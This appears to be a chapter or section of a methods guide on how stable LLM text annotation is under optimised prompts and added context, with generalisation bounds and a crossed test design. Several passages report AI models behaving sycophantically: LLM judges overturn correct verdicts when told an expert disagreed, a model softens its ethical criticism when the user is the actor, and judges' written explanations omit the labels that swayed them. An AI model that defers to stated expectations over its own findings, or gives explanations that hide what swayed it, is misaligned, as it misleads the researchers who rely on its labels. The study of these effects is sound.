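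One study optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on the GSM8K mathematics problems, then tested them with four small models on puzzles with five and seven objects and on two other sets of arithmetic problems. Across 24 combinations of model and test, prompts from TextGrad, an ordinary optimiser, did worse than a fixed request to reason step by step in 14, better in seven and equally well in three. Prompts from another optimiser, TextReg, did better than the fixed request in 21.

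The results support the warning that optimised prompts can do worse than a simple one on related tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the change of task is the cause. Fu and colleagues optimised all the prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on other models, so every test changed the model as well as the task. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on five-object logic puzzles was 57.0% with the fixed request and 46.1% with TextGrad's prompts. The harder puzzles may not explain the difference, because TextGrad's prompts might have suited Phi-3.5-mini badly on any puzzle.

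Narrow rules can be useful in annotation. If a national parliament often debates arms subsidies, a rule for coding them may correct hundreds of labels. The same rule is useless for city council speeches, and it could cause wrong labels if the model applied it to grants for local businesses. A researcher who moves her prompt to a new collection should therefore recheck each narrow rule and expect to keep the general definitions.

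### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Some computer scientists have tried to prove that optimised prompts will work on new data. Their tool is a generalisation bound, which limits how far the true error rate can exceed the one measured during the search. A standard version for a single chosen prompt is

true error ≤ measured error + √((−log P + log(n/δ))/(2n))

Here n is the number of labelled texts, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and P is the probability a language model assigns to the text of the prompt, calculated without the labelled texts. The bound remains valid even though the software chose the prompt for its score on those texts, because it allows in advance for every prompt the search might have picked. The margin it adds is larger for improbable prompts, of which there are many more.

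Suppose a short, natural prompt has −log P = 20. With 200 labelled texts and δ = 0.1, its true error is at most 26 percentage points above the measured error. With 10,000 texts, the limit is 4 points. For a long, unusual prompt with −log P = 100, the limit with 200 texts is 52 points, which is almost no guarantee.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied a related bound to online comments that people had labelled as hate speech or not. They calculated P with a short description of the task in front of the prompt, which makes sensible prompts more probable and the bound tighter. Their best result was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had an error bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt that software had optimised only for accuracy had a test error of 14.1% but a bound of 163%, which is uninformative because an error rate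 cannot exceed 100%. The test errors were too close to show that simpler prompts were more accurate.

An upper limit of 46.8% on the error rate is little practical help, since guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong. The limit is still a theoretical achievement for such small samples. A researcher would learn more from a simple held-out test, because 400 unused texts would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

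Both methods also require that the new texts come from the same source as the labelled ones, and that the model and the rest of the prompt stay the same. Using more texts does not remove this requirement. A bound for comments from one website is therefore not guaranteed to hold for parliamentary speeches, for a different model, or after a user adds two paragraphs of background to the prompt.

### Context that supplies a missing rule

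Users add paragraphs that describe the project, explain where the texts came from, pass on a colleague's opinion or mention what they hope to find. The author of a pipeline cannot test every possible addition, but can expect different effects from different kinds of information. An addition may supply a rule or definition the model needs, have no bearing on the label, or reveal the answer the user expects. One short note can contain all three kinds: "These speeches are from the 2008 banking crisis. 'Intervention' means buying bank shares. We expect the left to support it more."

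Labels ought to change when the model receives a definition it lacked, as they did in Wu and Xiao's test with invented vocabularies, so such a change is not a sign of fragility. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models labelled attributes of well-known people from memory when the text did not mention those attributes. This is a mistake if the variable is supposed to record what the text expresses. A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name eliminated these labels, as did hiding the names, but both remedies had drawbacks, mainly when the attribute was gender. When the text contradicted what the models knew, none of the three models chose the label they remembered.

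### Context with no bearing on the label

Ideally, irrelevant information would not change a language model's answers. Camuffo and colleagues tested this with the pair of business models described earlier by adding a sentence that said a named person backed the business model. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk moved the answers about 13 percentage points further than naming one of the researchers did.

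They describe this as contamination by fame, but the question was which business model an investor would think more likely to succeed. Backing from a rich and well-connected investor may improve a start-up's chances, so the name arguably should affect the answer. The name would clearly be irrelevant if the question were which description was better written.

Roles had a much larger effect. The answers differed by 16 points between an investor's and a founder's viewpoint, and by 85 points between a founder's and an environmental activist's. These differences are also hard to interpret, because asking for an activist's viewpoint may change what counts as success. Like the rewording results, they come from a single pair of texts, so they can't be used to estimate how much the effect would vary across other texts.

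Labels attached to an answer are a clearer case of irrelevant context, at least when the model can judge the answer itself. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that marking an answer as "New" made two LLM judges more likely to choose it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a similar preference for answers marked as recent. It also reports that judges favoured answers attributed to experts, then other people, then language models, then unknown sources. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned these labels. A researcher therefore cannot rule out an effect of background information by reading the model's reasons, and has to compare results with and without that information.

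By contrast, in the 64-prompt experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, including a description of the original study in the prompt had almost no average effect on agreement with human coders. Ordinary project descriptions may therefore disrupt results less than named backers or assigned viewpoints.

### Context that reveals the expected answer

A prompt can favour one answer without stating any opinion. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to label whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested the same sentence pairs with four prompts, one neutral and three that each drew attention to one of these labels. Depending on the model, between 24% and 57% of the pairs got different labels under different prompts.

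Accuracy is a poor warning that a prompt has skewed the results. Qwen3-4B, the most robust of the three models, was 86.4% accurate with the prompt that emphasised contradictions and 85.8% accurate with the neutral prompt, but the share of pairs it labelled as contradictions was 8 points higher with the former. A researcher measuring how often speakers contradict their party's manifesto could therefore get a higher figure just by telling the model she was looking for contradictions. On a fact-checking task, Mistral-7B recognised 38% of true claims as supported when the prompt emphasised refuting evidence, down from 71%.

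*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a subtler hint. A model read a juror's account of hiding a connection to the defendant. It called the conduct unethical when asked for an independent judgement, but softened its criticism when the same account appeared as the user's own story. A user who mentions that she wrote some of the texts in her collection might therefore affect how the model rates them.

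*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on stated verdicts. Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B judge whether an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, had completed its task. The judges could run code, open files and query databases to check the work. They were tested on five datasets for which a program could determine the correct verdicts.

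Each judge first assessed an item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed it three more times with an added note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The main measure, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong, was above zero for every judge on every dataset and reached 40% in the worst case. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then failed the agent because the note said some requirements were unmet.

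Some of these reversals are probably noise, although Brown and colleagues used majorities to limit it. If a judge gets a difficult item right in 60% of runs, a correct majority of three will be followed by a wrong one 35% of the time even without a note. Further comparisons make it unlikely that noise explains the whole effect. For these, Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a failed attempt contained:

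- A note that asserted an error was present had much more influence than a request to check for it.
- "Definitely" had more influence than "likely", and "might" had the least.
- A claim attributed to a domain expert had the most influence, and one attributed to an earlier LLM judge had the least.
- A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as an unrelated note of the same length.

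These comparisons separate the effect of a stated answer from the effect of extra text. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses a related design for factual questions, in which the user states a belief, either alone or with a claim of expertise.

A judge that is unsure of its own work might reasonably defer to a specialist who has already checked it. However, Brown and colleagues found that most of the wrong reversals by the two Claude models (75% for Opus and 67% for Sonnet) followed an investigation that had reached the right answer. Both models also changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations, perhaps because difficult items take more steps. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes but did not eliminate them, and they also prevented some corrections of wrong verdicts.

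Someone using a model to annotate texts is more likely to mention a hypothesis than to state a verdict on each one. Her note would probably have less influence than a confident expert's, but about one in ten correct verdicts still changed when the note said that its author had only skimmed the work and thought the agent might have failed.

Including a hypothesis in the prompt is also particularly harmful because it can push labels in opposite directions in the two groups the user wants to compare. Suppose 8% of each party's speeches are close calls on whether they criticise the courts, and the model would normally flag half of them. If the hypothesis makes the model label every close call as the user expects, the share flagged rises by 4 points for one party and falls by 4 for the other, creating an 8-point gap where none exists.

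Overall accuracy might not reveal the problem, as with prompts A and B in the earlier example. In a simulation from *Benchmark Illusion*, one annotator is 93.8% accurate even though it misses 3% of the true cases in one group and 30% in the other.

### A crossed test of contexts and datasets

Researchers would need a crossed test, in which every context is paired with every dataset, to support a claim that a pipeline is robust to background information. This design separates the effect of a context from the effect of the texts it is paired with. The prompt must be final before the test, and none of the test datasets should have been used to develop it.

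A reasonable set of contexts for comparing two groups would be the following.

| Added context | Expected result if the pipeline is robust |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| Unrelated text of the same length as the other additions | No change |
| Ordinary project description | No change |
| A definition the task needs | Better agreement with labels that follow the definition |
| Hypothesis that the first group has the higher share | No change |
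| Hypothesis that the second group has the higher share | No change |

The unrelated text shows how much of any change comes from length alone. A test that compares several definitions needs similar controls. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes a design that separates the effect of a definition's meaning from the effects of its length, style and number of examples.

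Comparing results under the two hypotheses can reveal bias without human labels. If the gap between the groups is 12 points when the note predicts a higher share in the first group and 7 points when it predicts the reverse, the result shifts by 5 points between the notes. Repeated runs without any note would show how much of that shift could be noise.

For accuracy, the researchers would calculate the change from the baseline on each dataset and treat these changes as the sample. Suppose the ordinary project description lowers accuracy by 1 point on average, this effect has a standard deviation of 3 points between datasets, and the variation between texts is the same as before. With 30 datasets of 200 texts each, the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to +0.5 points. This result would support the researchers' claim if they had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to 3 points.

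With the same 6,000 texts from only three datasets, the interval would run from about −8.8 to +6.8 points. A researcher could truthfully report that the context had no significant effect, even though a loss of 8 points would still be possible. Failing to find an effect is evidence of robustness only if the test was precise enough to detect an effect large enough to matter.

Testing six contexts on 30 datasets of 200 texts each, with two models and two runs of each combination, would take 144,000 model calls. That is far fewer than the 3.1 million labels in the stability tests by Barrie and colleagues, and public datasets already include human labels. The harder part is finding 30 datasets that resemble the data users will bring. Two models would be too few to support a claim about models in general, so the researchers should name the ones they tested.

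The background notes used in testing are also a sample, and notes written by the pipeline's author are likely to be tidier than those of real users, who paste in emails, grant proposals and half-formed opinions. Researchers could collect notes from a few dozen users, group them by type and draw test notes from each group. They should report the worst combinations of notes and dataset alongside the average, since a user with an unusual dataset may get results like the worst ones. A pipeline's author can also limit what users may add, for example by providing a field for definitions but none for hypotheses, so that the results need to hold for fewer kinds of notes. Human coders are often not told the hypothesis either, so that it doesn't influence their coding.
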